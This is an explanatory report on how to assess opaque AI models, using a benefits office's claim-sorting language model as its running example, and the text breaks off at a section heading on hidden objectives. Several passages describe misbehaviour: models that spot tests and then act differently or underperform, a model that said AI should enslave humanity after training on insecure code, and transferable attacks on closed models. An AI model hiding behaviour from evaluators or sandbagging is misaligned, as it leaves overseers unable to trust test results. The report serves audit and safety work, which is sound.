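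Random variation in a model's outputs makes its failure rate harder to interpret, although a rate measured on a large sample is still valid because the variation affects the tests and the real claims alike. A model that wrongly refuses one eligible claim in 200 might always refuse the same few people, or it might give every eligible claimant a one-in-200 chance of refusal. If the office ran 200 eligible claims 20 times each, it would expect about 20 refusals in either case. In the first case they would probably all fall on one or two claimants, while in the second they would be scattered over many.

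The remedy for mistaken refusals depends on whether they all fall on one claimant or are scattered across many. In the first case, the analyst can study the claimant's file and look for others like it. In the second, resubmitting a claim will nearly always correct the mistake, but people in the same position get different decisions for no reason. The analyst can't tell the two cases apart by running each file only once. An investigator may also be unable to reproduce a past refusal by giving the model the same file, so the office has to keep a record of every answer.

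### Abilities that nobody specified

Safety engineers usually begin a hazard analysis by listing what a component does, then ask how each function could go wrong. The list for the decision tree is short. A language model learns to continue text of every kind and picks up abilities that its developer never specified and may not know about. The office's model might be able to guess a claimant's ethnicity from her name or an illness from a list of her appointments. Neither ability would appear on the engineers' list, because nobody asked for it.

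Suppliers' documents do not always show which of a model's abilities were intentional. Wan and colleagues found that seven of the 13 companies listed the abilities they had trained for in the later stages of development. The others tended to describe what their models could do without identifying the intended abilities.

Training a model for one task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Kaplan describes an experiment in which other researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity. Someone assessing its new coding skill would have had no obvious reason to ask those questions.

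A hazard analysis cannot be complete without a complete list of the model's abilities. How serious this is depends on what the system lets the model do. An unexpected ability to write persuasive letters is harmless if the office's software accepts only three possible answers, but an ability to guess ethnicity could still influence which of the three the model gives.

### Recognising a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use, and some behave differently when they recognize a test. This could make a model look safer than it is, or less safe if it behaves badly in a simulation because nothing there has real consequences. A model might also perform below its ability in a test of dangerous skills.

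Researchers can study whether a model recognises tests by counting how often it remarks on one without being asked. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These counts are a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise a test and not mention it.

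Li and colleagues instead gave 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model directly which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A score of 0.89 means the model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation about 89 percent of the time. Among the closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each company's newest model scored highest.

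A model that recognizes tests well when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works, or act on its suspicions. Models also mistake real use for tests. In a separate experiment with six models, about half of the answers called real coding sessions tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, adds that different benchmarks may measure different aspects of test recognition, so a single score can mislead.

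The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues cite studies in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to test recognition and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Kaplan cites another study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Kaplan's own experiments showed no sign that the questions that looked most like tests distorted the results, although Kaplan doesn't rule this out. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a model was well behaved, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

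Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help an assessor. Suppose the office's model wrongly refuses one in 200 eligible claims that it classifies as tests, and one in 50 that it classifies as real. If it classifies every claim in a trial as a test, the trial will give a figure close to one in 200, and a larger trial will give the same figure with more statistical confidence. If the model also misclassifies half of the real claims as tests, the true rate in use will be about one in 80. An assessor can't calculate that rate from the trial, because the trial includes no claims that the model classifies as real.

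There is no obvious reason why a model would sort benefit claims less accurately outside a test, and the office can easily guard against the possibility by running the model on new claims as they arrive, in their normal format, while caseworkers make the actual decisions. The model would then have few clues that it was being tested. It is much harder to test this way for whether a model would deceive its operators or misuse access to other systems, because an assessor can't safely wait for a real opportunity. Test recognition should therefore lower confidence in results about deception or misuse far more than in a measured error rate on routine work.

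### When the deployer can assess only its own application

*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) starts from the premise that a deployer, such as a benefits office, has little power to make a large AI company disclose its data or open its model to inspection. The paper distinguishes the company that develops a model, the model itself and the application built with it. Deployers usually can't examine the company and can examine the model only from outside, so Pinacho-Davidson proposes that they concentrate on the application, where they know the users, the rules and the possible harm.

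The proposal is based on "zero trust" in computer security, in which no part of a system is trusted in advance. It begins with general tests, in which automated tools send the model awkward or hostile messages. Each failure gets a severity rating, which is higher the more harmful the answer is and the easier it was to provoke.

The deployer then uses its own knowledge of the work to test the whole application. The benefits office, for example, would check whether the system finds the right benefit rule, applies it to realistic claims and treats different groups of claimants fairly. Every important answer would also come with a digitally signed report listing the context, the documents the system retrieved and the components involved. The deployer would keep checking while the application is in use, because the supplier may change the model.

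Nobody has yet tested the proposal, but its central point is sound. The same flaw in a model can be trivial in one application and serious in another, and the deployer can best tell which. However, the severity rule might work badly for a benefits office. Claimants have money at stake and some will try to manipulate the software, so a failure that takes effort to provoke could still be common.

The signed reports could show that the system retrieved the rule on second jobs and then refused the claim, but not why the model applied the rule. In NIST's terms, they provide transparency about what happened, but the model's working remains opaque.

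If 50 benefits offices each tested only their own application, they might all miss the same rare fault in the model they share. Each office would have too few benefit claims to notice it, and the supplier could see the pattern but might have no duty to look for it. Application testing can support a claim about one system, with one version of a model, in one setting, but it gives an assessor little basis for a claim about the model in general.

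### Small components and large models compared

The table compares a typical small component, whose developer has handed over the model and its data, with a typical large model that a customer accesses through an API.

| | Small component | Large model through an API |
|---|---|---|
| **What is known** | The task, the input range, the training data and the exact version | The supplier's description, its published test results and usually a log of changes |
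| **What can be tested** | Error rates for each listed condition; for some networks, a proof over a whole range of inputs | Error rates on a sample of the deployer's own cases, for the version and settings in use at the time |
| **What stays unknown** | Conditions that nobody listed; the meaning of most weights, if the component is a neural network | Why the model gave an answer, what its training data lacked, what else it can do, and whether it behaves the same outside tests or after an update |

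Many systems fall between these columns. An open-weight model is a large model whose developer lets anyone download the weights. An office that runs its own copy can freeze the version, control the settings and let specialists examine the internal values. But the weights are no easier to understand, and the developer may keep the training data secret. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three influential developers of open-weight models, averaged only 30 points in the Transparency Index.

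A large model that does one narrow job is another intermediate case. If the office trains an open-weight model on its own claims and accepts only three answers, it can define an error precisely and measure how often errors occur. Rystrøm and colleagues would still class the model as a general-purpose system because of its broad earlier training. Its input is also still free text, and the extra training may have changed more than the office intended. Kaplan notes that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training, so the office should repeat the supplier's safety tests on the retrained model as well as running its own tests on claims.

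The terms of supply can also make a simple model harder to assess. A decision tree that a vendor sold only as an online service and updated without notice would have several of the unknowns in the right-hand column.

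## Explanations as a mitigation

The benefits office could avoid much of the problem by using the decision tree. If it keeps the language model, it can add explanations, such as a list of the facts that most affected the result, a statement of what would have changed it, or the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for auditors, lists the explanation tools SHAP and LIME among techniques for examining a system whose workings are hidden. How much weight an assessor should give an explanation depends on what the office uses it for.

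### Catching an error and assessing a model

A caseworker about to confirm a refusal needs help with that one file. Suppose the screen gives "second job: café, £700 a month" as a reason for the refusal. She checks the payslips, sees that the job ended in March, and cancels the refusal. The explanation was useful even if it left out half of what influenced the model, because it pointed her to a mistake she could check.

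The analyst wants to know how the model will treat claims that nobody has read yet. If the explanations for 500 refusals mention jobs and income but never nationality, she can conclude that nationality plays no part only if the explanations are faithful, meaning that they match the model's computation. A model could refuse people with foreign names more often while its explanations kept citing their jobs. Caseworkers would still catch some errors with these explanations, but the analyst would wrongly conclude that nationality had no effect.

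Kapusta and colleagues credit explanations with both kinds of benefit but test neither.

### How Shapley values divide a score

Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to one output. SHAP, the best-known tool, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among the players of a game. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the output as the winnings.

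Suppose a simple model gives each claim a refusal score based on two facts:

| Income near the limit | Second job | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 |

If the four kinds of claimant are equally common, the average score is 4. A woman with both features scores 10, which leaves 6 points above the average to explain. The method adds her features one at a time and averages the scores of everyone who shares the features added so far. That average is 7 for people with an income near the limit and 6 for people with a second job.

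Her income adds 3 points if it comes first (from 4 to 7) and 4 points if it comes second (from 6 to 10), so its Shapley value is 3.5. Her second job adds 2 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, which gives 2.5. The two values add up to the 6 points. For any number of inputs, the value of input i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that excludes input i. With two inputs, both weights are one half.

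The number of sets of inputs doubles with each extra input and passes a billion at 30 inputs. If every word of a 500-word letter counts as an input, the number of sets has 151 digits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact values is NP-hard in general, so tools usually approximate them.

Even exact values can mislead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs, A and B. If A is yes, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is no, the output is 1.5 when B is yes and −0.5 when B is no. When both inputs are yes, the output can change only if A changes.

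The average output is 0.75 over all four combinations, 1 when only A is known, 1.25 when only B is known, and 1 when both are known. A therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. B adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. B gets all the credit, even though changing B alone could not have changed the result.

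These SHAP values are arguably correct, because they divide up the difference between this output and the average. But a caseworker who reads them probably wants to know which fact the refusal depended on, and here they would lead her to check the wrong one.

Létoffé and his co-authors prefer a logic-based approach. They look for a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output regardless of the other inputs, which in this example is A alone, and derive corrected scores from such sets. As in formal verification, the guarantee must hold for every possible input, so it is much easier to obtain for a small model than for one that processes letters.

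### Saliency maps and random weights

For images, an attribution is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network had learned, so a map that explains the network should change too.

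Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when parts of the network were random, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network was random. In the Integrated Gradients map, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random, although the signs of the pixel scores no longer matched those in the original map.

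In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained new networks on them. The networks memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Some of the maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. Some methods would outline a worker's hand in much the same way even for an untrained network, so an engineer at the press factory might be wrongly reassured by such a map.

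*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, argued that the choice of tasks could distort such results. When it used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed. The reply still accepted that nobody should debug a model with a map that is independent of it. The case against Guided Backpropagation is therefore weaker than it looked in 2018, but an assessor still has good reason to ask a supplier for a randomisation test.

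### Formal limits on attribution

A method can pass a randomisation test and still give the wrong answer to a practical question, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines such questions for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference from the average output, as 3.5 and 2.5 did. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each score depends only on that input's own effect.

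"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves a limit on some methods that score how much each input contributes to a model's output. In a sufficiently flexible class of models, which typically includes neural networks, an input can get the same score in two models even though raising it raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which model they have and, in the worst case, does no better than guessing without looking at the model.

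Because a worst-case proof might not matter much for the models people train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets. For 20 examples per network, they tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods such as plain gradients could do better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

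The result does not apply to every model. For example, most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly, but anyone can already read a linear model's weights.

This matters for claims that an input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. A benefits office could make the same mistake by reporting that its model ignores nationality because nationality has a score near zero.

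Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. In the experiments, they established the right answers by making 20 copies of each example and varying one input by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. The office could do this with a claimant's income and see directly whether the decision changes. This is black-box testing, so the result covers only the files the office tries. The method is also harder to use with letters, because changing one fact may mean rewriting several sentences.

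Some explanations already come in a form the office can test this way. Compact describes a fictional lender that tells a rejected applicant she would have got the loan with €500 more monthly income. This is a counterfactual explanation, and an auditor can check it by rerunning the application with the higher income. If the model then approves the loan, the explanation is true of the model. The test doesn't show that the model was right to refuse her or that it treats other applicants the same way.

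### Correlated inputs and retraining

Work from 2026 has mostly described these failures more precisely. The survey on combinatorial optimisation still lists sensitivity to correlated inputs and misleading importance scores among the limits of Shapley methods. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that even exact Shapley explanations can violate a consistency requirement for redundant inputs, where one is derived from another.

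*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, examines how retraining a model can change which inputs rank as most important. In lending data, income and the ratio of debt to income are usually strongly correlated. A model can rely mainly on either, and small random differences in training may decide which. In the paper's example, income ranked first in about half of 20 retrained models and the debt ratio ranked first in the rest. The paper reports such unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets.

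One paper proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can match each model, stay the same after retraining and put them all in order. It proposes averaging the scores over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie where the data do not settle the order. In the paper's tests, this cut reversals to below 1 percent.

How serious this instability is depends on what the assessor has to decide. If the office plans to keep using one model without retraining it, a ranking that would change after retraining may still describe that model correctly. The average over 25 models could be less useful to her, because the office will use only one of them. Instability matters more if she wants to approve a training process, or if the office retrains every year and gives claimants a different main reason each time. The office also cannot use this averaging method on a purchased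 language model, because it cannot train the model itself.

### Explanations in a safety argument

Explanations can still be useful evidence when they lead to something engineers can check. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) wrote part of a safety argument for a model that predicts whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. They chose a neural network because it performed better than the readable alternatives, with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree.

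The developers were unsure whether to train on patients who had come off the ventilator and needed it again within 48 hours, so they trained one network with these patients and one without. They found a patient for whom the two networks' predictions differed, then used a method called influence functions to estimate which training records had made the prediction for that patient worse. Some of those records came from the patients they were unsure about, so they excluded that whole group from the training data.

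They also averaged each input's importance over the whole data set. Sedation and oxygen supply ranked near the top, and age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero, as clinicians would expect. For one patient, they generated three counterfactuals, each of which changed at least five of the model's 25 inputs to reverse the prediction. They presented this as a sign that small errors in the data would not affect the result.

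The influence functions gave the most useful evidence, because they led to a change in the training data whose effect engineers can measure. The importance scores are weaker evidence that the model ignores ethnicity, because an input can have a low average importance and still decide the outcome for a few patients. A better check would be to change the recorded ethnicity and run the model again. The three counterfactuals don't rule out a smaller change that would also reverse the prediction, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient is not enough to show robustness.

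Some researchers conclude that explanations have a valuable role in a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves. They add that the field has no agreed measures for judging explanation methods. An assessor who receives a page of importance scores therefore has no standard for how accurate those scores need to be.

### The Ward and Habli pattern

An assurance case can at least state what an explanation is supposed to achieve. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument whose main claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. To support that claim, a developer has to show that the explanation method explains the right thing and is faithful enough to the model, and that the explanation reaches the right audience at the right time, in the right setting and in a format that suits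 them.

For the software that sorts claims, the evidence would differ between the two uses:

| Claim to support | Caseworker checking a refusal | Analyst assessing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Right type | The facts behind this refusal | Behaviour across all kinds of claim |
| Faithful enough | Often points to the actual mistake | Agrees with direct tests on altered files |
| Right time | Before the refusal letter goes out | Before approval and after every update |
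| Right setting | On the screen where she handles the file | Where she can run test files |
| Right audience | Someone who knows the benefit rules | Someone who also knows statistics |
| Right format | The relevant passage of the claimant's letter | Error rates for different groups of claimants |

A printout of the decision tree's questions can meet nearly all of these requirements. The language model can meet the last four with a well-designed screen and a good test environment. Type and faithfulness are much harder for it to meet, and the analyst depends on them most. The pattern requires separate evidence for each claim. If an assessment scheme instead gave equal credit for each row, the office could get four out of six without showing that its explanations are at all accurate about the model.

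Ward and Habli give the example of a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One neural network turns a retinal scan into a map of the tissues, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and referral. Clinicians can inspect the map alongside the diagnosis, and the two steps resemble how clinicians work. Ward and Habli accept this as transparency of the system's logic, although nobody has explained either network.

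That seems reasonable for a clinician who wants to catch a badly drawn map. It helps an assessor less, because she can't see why the second network produces a wrong diagnosis from a correct map. The benefits office could do better if the language model only copied the facts from a letter onto a form and the decision tree made the decision from the form. A caseworker could then check the form against the letter, and the analyst could read the decision tree.

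The pattern organises an argument but doesn't show how faithful is faithful enough. Ward and Habli left its evaluation by practitioners to future work.

### Reasoning that a model writes before answering

Many large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In one respect, this is better evidence than an attribution score. A model produces each word from all the text before it, so the written reasoning can affect the answer. An explanation that the office requests after a refusal cannot have affected that refusal.

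But the model also processes the file through internal values that never appear as text, and nothing ensures that its written explanation includes everything that influenced the result. Similarly, it may detect a test without its output showing this.

The analyst can check for omissions by planting a known influence. Suppose she takes 1,000 claims that the model paid and adds a note to each file saying that a colleague would refuse the claim. The model now refuses 110 of them. When she reruns the same claims without the note, it refuses ten, because its answers vary a little between runs. The note therefore caused about 100 refusals. If the written reasoning mentions the note in only 30 cases, it left out the cause of roughly 70 refusals.

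A perfect result on this test would still cover only one kind of influence. A model's reasoning might mention a colleague's note every time but never mention that a foreign name counted against someone. The analyst would have to change the names to test for that, and she would then learn more from the model's decisions than from its reasoning.

She can also change the reasoning itself, an approach similar to Adebayo's randomisation tests. Suppose the model has written that the café job ended in March and is about to pay the claim. She edits the sentence so that the claimant still works there, then lets the model continue. If it pays anyway, the decision probably did not depend on that sentence. This test requires access to the full reasoning, and some suppliers show customers only a summary.

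Written reasoning is more useful to the caseworker. If she reads that a claimant has two jobs and the file shows one, she has found an error, whether or not it caused the refusal. If she finds no errors, she can't conclude that the model made none, because it may have left out the part that was wrong. Written reasoning therefore helps an assessor more in finding faults than in ruling them out.

An assessor can mistake readable reasoning for the component-level understanding that Lee and colleagues find missing for large neural networks. An analyst who has read 200 sensible explanations knows what the model tends to write, but she still needs tests to find out how often it wrongly refuses people.

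### Whether explanations help people reject errors

Kapusta and colleagues count confidence in a system's outputs among the benefits of explanation, and observe that operators may be reluctant to trust advice that nobody can explain. That confidence is useful when the advice is right, but a convincing explanation of wrong advice can lead a caseworker to dismiss a justified doubt.

Ward and Habli distinguish how satisfying an explanation is from how faithful it is. They cite Lakkaraju and Bastani's work on how misleading explanations can manipulate users' trust, even when they closely match a model's outputs. Such explanations may not capture causes. Several quite different ones may fit the same model equally well, and a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation. An office could therefore worsen its staff's judgement by choosing the explanation they like best from several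 that fit.

The office can measure the effect on its own staff by giving one group of caseworkers the explanations and another group the same files without them. Suppose each group checks 200 refusals, of which 20 are wrong, with these invented results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals that caseworkers overturn | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Correct refusals that caseworkers overturn | 9 of 180 | 3 of 180 |
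| Total mistakes after checking | 17 | 14 |

Overall accuracy rises from 91.5 to 93 percent, so a supplier could truthfully report that explanations improved decisions. But the number of eligible people who lose their benefit also rises, from eight to 11. The explanations make caseworkers more willing to agree with the software, whether it is right or wrong. An assessor concerned about wrongful refusals should check the first row of the table as well as the total.

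The trial's error rate of one in ten refusals may be much higher than caseworkers see in ordinary work, and people who find errors often are likely to stay alert. The office could reduce this problem by hiding a few known errors among real files over several months, as long as somebody corrects them before any letters go out. It would also need far more than 20 wrong refusals to tell whether a difference between nine and 12 was real or due to chance.

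If a larger trial gave the same result, the office should give the explanations no credit for reducing wrongful refusals. It could still send each refused claimant a counterfactual, checked by rerunning her file, so she would know which fact to contest if the office had recorded it wrongly.

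## Access to documents, data and model internals

The benefits office needs only its own files and a connection to the supplier's computers to test its language model. A supplier could also give an assessor documents, training data or the model itself. Documents and data reduce the opacity that comes from withheld information. Reducing inherent opacity requires access to the weights and internal values, and attempts so far have had modest results.

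### Levels of access

| Access | Opacity it reduces | Claim it can support at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Withheld information, as far as the supplier chooses to publish it | The supplier intended the model for this kind of work |
| Confidential documents | Withheld information about design, internal tests and known faults | The supplier looked for a particular fault and reported what it found |
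| Queries | Neither kind | The error rate on claims like those in the test |
| Training data | Withheld information about what the model could have learned | The current benefit rules were in the data, and the test questions were not |
| White-box access | Withheld weights and some inherent opacity | Specialists searched the model's internals for a named problem, with a stated method and result |

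The order is roughly that of suppliers' reluctance, although developers of open-weight models release the weights and may still withhold the training data.

The office can use public documents to hold a supplier to its claims, but not to check whether those claims are true. Confidential documents are more useful, mainly because they are more likely to describe problems with the model. For example, if the supplier's own tests found that the model confuses dates in handwritten letters, the analyst could write 200 letters with the kinds of dates it confuses, instead of hoping that her sample contained some.

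Queries produce evidence about the system itself, whereas documents contain only the supplier's account of it, but the model remains as opaque as before. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least query access. Queries work on any kind of model, let an auditor try cases that have not yet come up, and carry less risk than deeper access. Their results may not match behaviour in practice, although the paper treats a match as guaranteed. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o behaved quite differently through the API and on the chat website.

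With access to the training data, the analyst could search it for the benefit rules. If she found only an old edition, she would expect the model to make mistakes about later changes, even before testing it. If she found the current rules, she would still have to test whether the model had learned them. Nobody can read all the training data of a large model, so she would also miss problems she did not think to search for.

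### The argument for more than queries

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the best-known case for deeper access. They give the name "outside-the-box" to documents, code and training data, and "grey-box" to partial access to a model's internal workings. (Pinacho-Davidson uses "grey-box" for something else, a test that draws on knowledge of the application and its users.)

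One argument for giving assessors white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, is that it helps them find rare failures. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether changing one word in a claimant's letter could make the model approve a false claim. A letter of 500 words and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow 25 million such changes. If she can only query the model, she has to try them one by one or guess. With white-box access, she can calculate a gradient, which estimates how much a small change in each part of the input would raise or lower the output. She can then rank the changes and test only the most promising. The estimate is rough for text because words, unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't change by small amounts.

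Gradient methods also find different failures, because they often produce strings that look like gibberish and that a human tester would be very unlikely to try. An attacker may not need the supplier's weights to find these failures, though. Casper and colleagues note that researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes such failures harder for an auditor to find but doesn't fully protect the supplier's customers from them.

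Querying a system tests the model together with everything else behind the interface. If the system does not act on an instruction hidden in a letter, the model may have resisted the instruction, or a separate filter may have removed it. The difference matters if the supplier later changes the filter. An auditor who can retrain the model can look for abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove, because retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of the safety training.

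White-box access can also provide evidence that a model lacks a piece of information. Casper and colleagues discuss a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a classifier could not tell from the model's internal values whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of polite answers. At the benefits office, a classifier could probably detect claimants' nationality, because the model reads names and letters, but this would not show how the model decides. If the classifier failed to detect nationality, a better one might still succeed.

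The paper surveys methods and does not compare audits of the same model at different levels of access, so it cannot show how many more faults audits with more access find. Its argument is strongest for rare failures and deliberate attacks. To estimate how often the model wrongly refuses ordinary claims, the office would learn more from another 1,000 well-chosen files than from the weights.

### Suppliers' objections

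Suppliers object that deeper access could leak their models and trade secrets. A leaked model could help competitors, and it could harm the public if someone removed its safeguards. While lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

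Three kinds of safeguard have been proposed. A technical one would let auditors run their analyses on the supplier's computers without copying the weights. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and send them to the supplier to run on the real one. Such a service is difficult to design because some harmless-looking outputs could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

Auditors could instead work at the supplier's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules could require them to keep information confidential, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk to confidentiality than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from each other.

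Security is a good reason not to send a copy of a valuable model to every benefits office, but a much weaker reason to refuse access to a few specialists who work on the supplier's own machines. Objections based on trade secrets are hardest to answer for training data, because a supplier may worry about copyright claims as well as competitors, and confidentiality rules might not protect the supplier if a court ordered disclosure.

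### What the EU AI Act requires

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies to keep technical documentation for any new general-purpose model they bring to market. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, which covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training process and main design choices, the origin and selection of the data, and the computing power and energy used. For models that the Act treats as a systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, it must also describe how the company evaluated the model and what it found.

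Organisations that build the model into their own systems receive a shorter set of documents. It covers the intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and the type and origin of the training data. The Act also requires these documents to give recipients a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and an office could cite this requirement when it asks for more. But the minimum list omits evaluation results and the reasons for design choices, and the supplier may protect its trade secrets.

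Companies must also publish a summary of their training content. Under the AI Office's template, they list the largest sources, including the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content collected (smaller companies can list fewer). An analyst could probably learn from this whether the data included a large newspaper, but a small government website with the benefit rules might not be listed.

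A benefits office that buys finished sorting software is not entitled to even the shorter set of documents, because the Act directs those to whoever builds the system. The Act separately requires vendors of high-risk systems, including software that assesses eligibility for public benefits, to give users instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. These instructions may help the office more than a description of the model would, since they concern the product it uses.

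Neither the office nor its vendor gets a right to the training data, the weights or an independent audit of the model. The European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, when the documents are not enough, and can appoint outside experts. The office would benefit only if the Commission published its findings. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from preparing either set of documents. An office that runs one of these models may have all the weights but very little explanation of how the developer produced them.

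### Reading concepts from activations

At every layer, a language model calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word in its text. Researchers try to work out which combinations of activations correspond to which concepts. In the earlier two-number example, a foreign pension raises both numbers by 1, while a second job raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1, so a file with both produces 2 and 0.

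A simple classifier like the one that separated test prompts from real ones is called a probe, and it needs labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to find combinations of activations without labels. It is trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. A successful one would rewrite 2 and 0 as one unit of "both numbers up" and one of "first up, second down". Researchers then name each item by reading the passages in which it is strongest. In principle, this could reveal a concept the analyst had never thought of.

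In 2024, Casper and colleagues cited sparse autoencoders as a recent attempt to study large models more thoroughly. Results since then have been mixed. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reported one failure in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training examples. Ordinary probes on the raw activations did better on the unfamiliar requests than probes on the autoencoder's dictionary items, and the team moved much of its effort to other methods.

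In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a test similar to Adebayo's randomisation test. They trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and an automated scoring method rated many of the dictionary items about as interpretable as those from trained models. An assessor should therefore not assume that a list of sensible-looking concepts shows what the model has learned.

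### The Jacobian lens

A newer method starts from the words a model might produce. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a "Jacobian lens" that estimates which words a set of activations tends to make a model say, immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate a table of average effects:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

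Here h(ℓ, t) is the list of activations at layer ℓ and text position t, and h(final, t′) is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first list changes the second. The average covers many positions in 1,000 sample texts. The researchers multiply a model's activations by this table, then use the model's final step to convert the product into a score for every word.

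Suppose a layer has only two activations, with values 1 and 3. On average, each unit of the first activation adds 2 to the later score of "pension", each unit of the second adds 1 to the later score of "fraud", and neither affects the other word's score. The scores are then 2 for "pension" and 3 for "fraud", so "fraud" comes first on the list, even if the model never writes it in this claimant's letter. Averaging separates the model's general tendency to produce a word from how it uses that word in one text.

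When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it picked up a bug in some code and a suspicious instruction in search results. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared, which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before. An assessor worried about test recognition can therefore repeat a test with the signs of recognition suppressed. Removing them may have other effects, so she would also need to check that the model's ordinary work had not changed.

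*J-Space*, an article on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try the method.

The basic version of the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it could find "pension" but would need an extension for "foreign widow's pension". Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. More importantly, the lens cannot read most of what the model represents. When the part it can read is suppressed, the model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, although it struggles with more complex reasoning. If the office's model had learned a simple association between foreign names and refusals, it might therefore act on it without any telling word appearing in the lens.

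### An audit for a hidden objective

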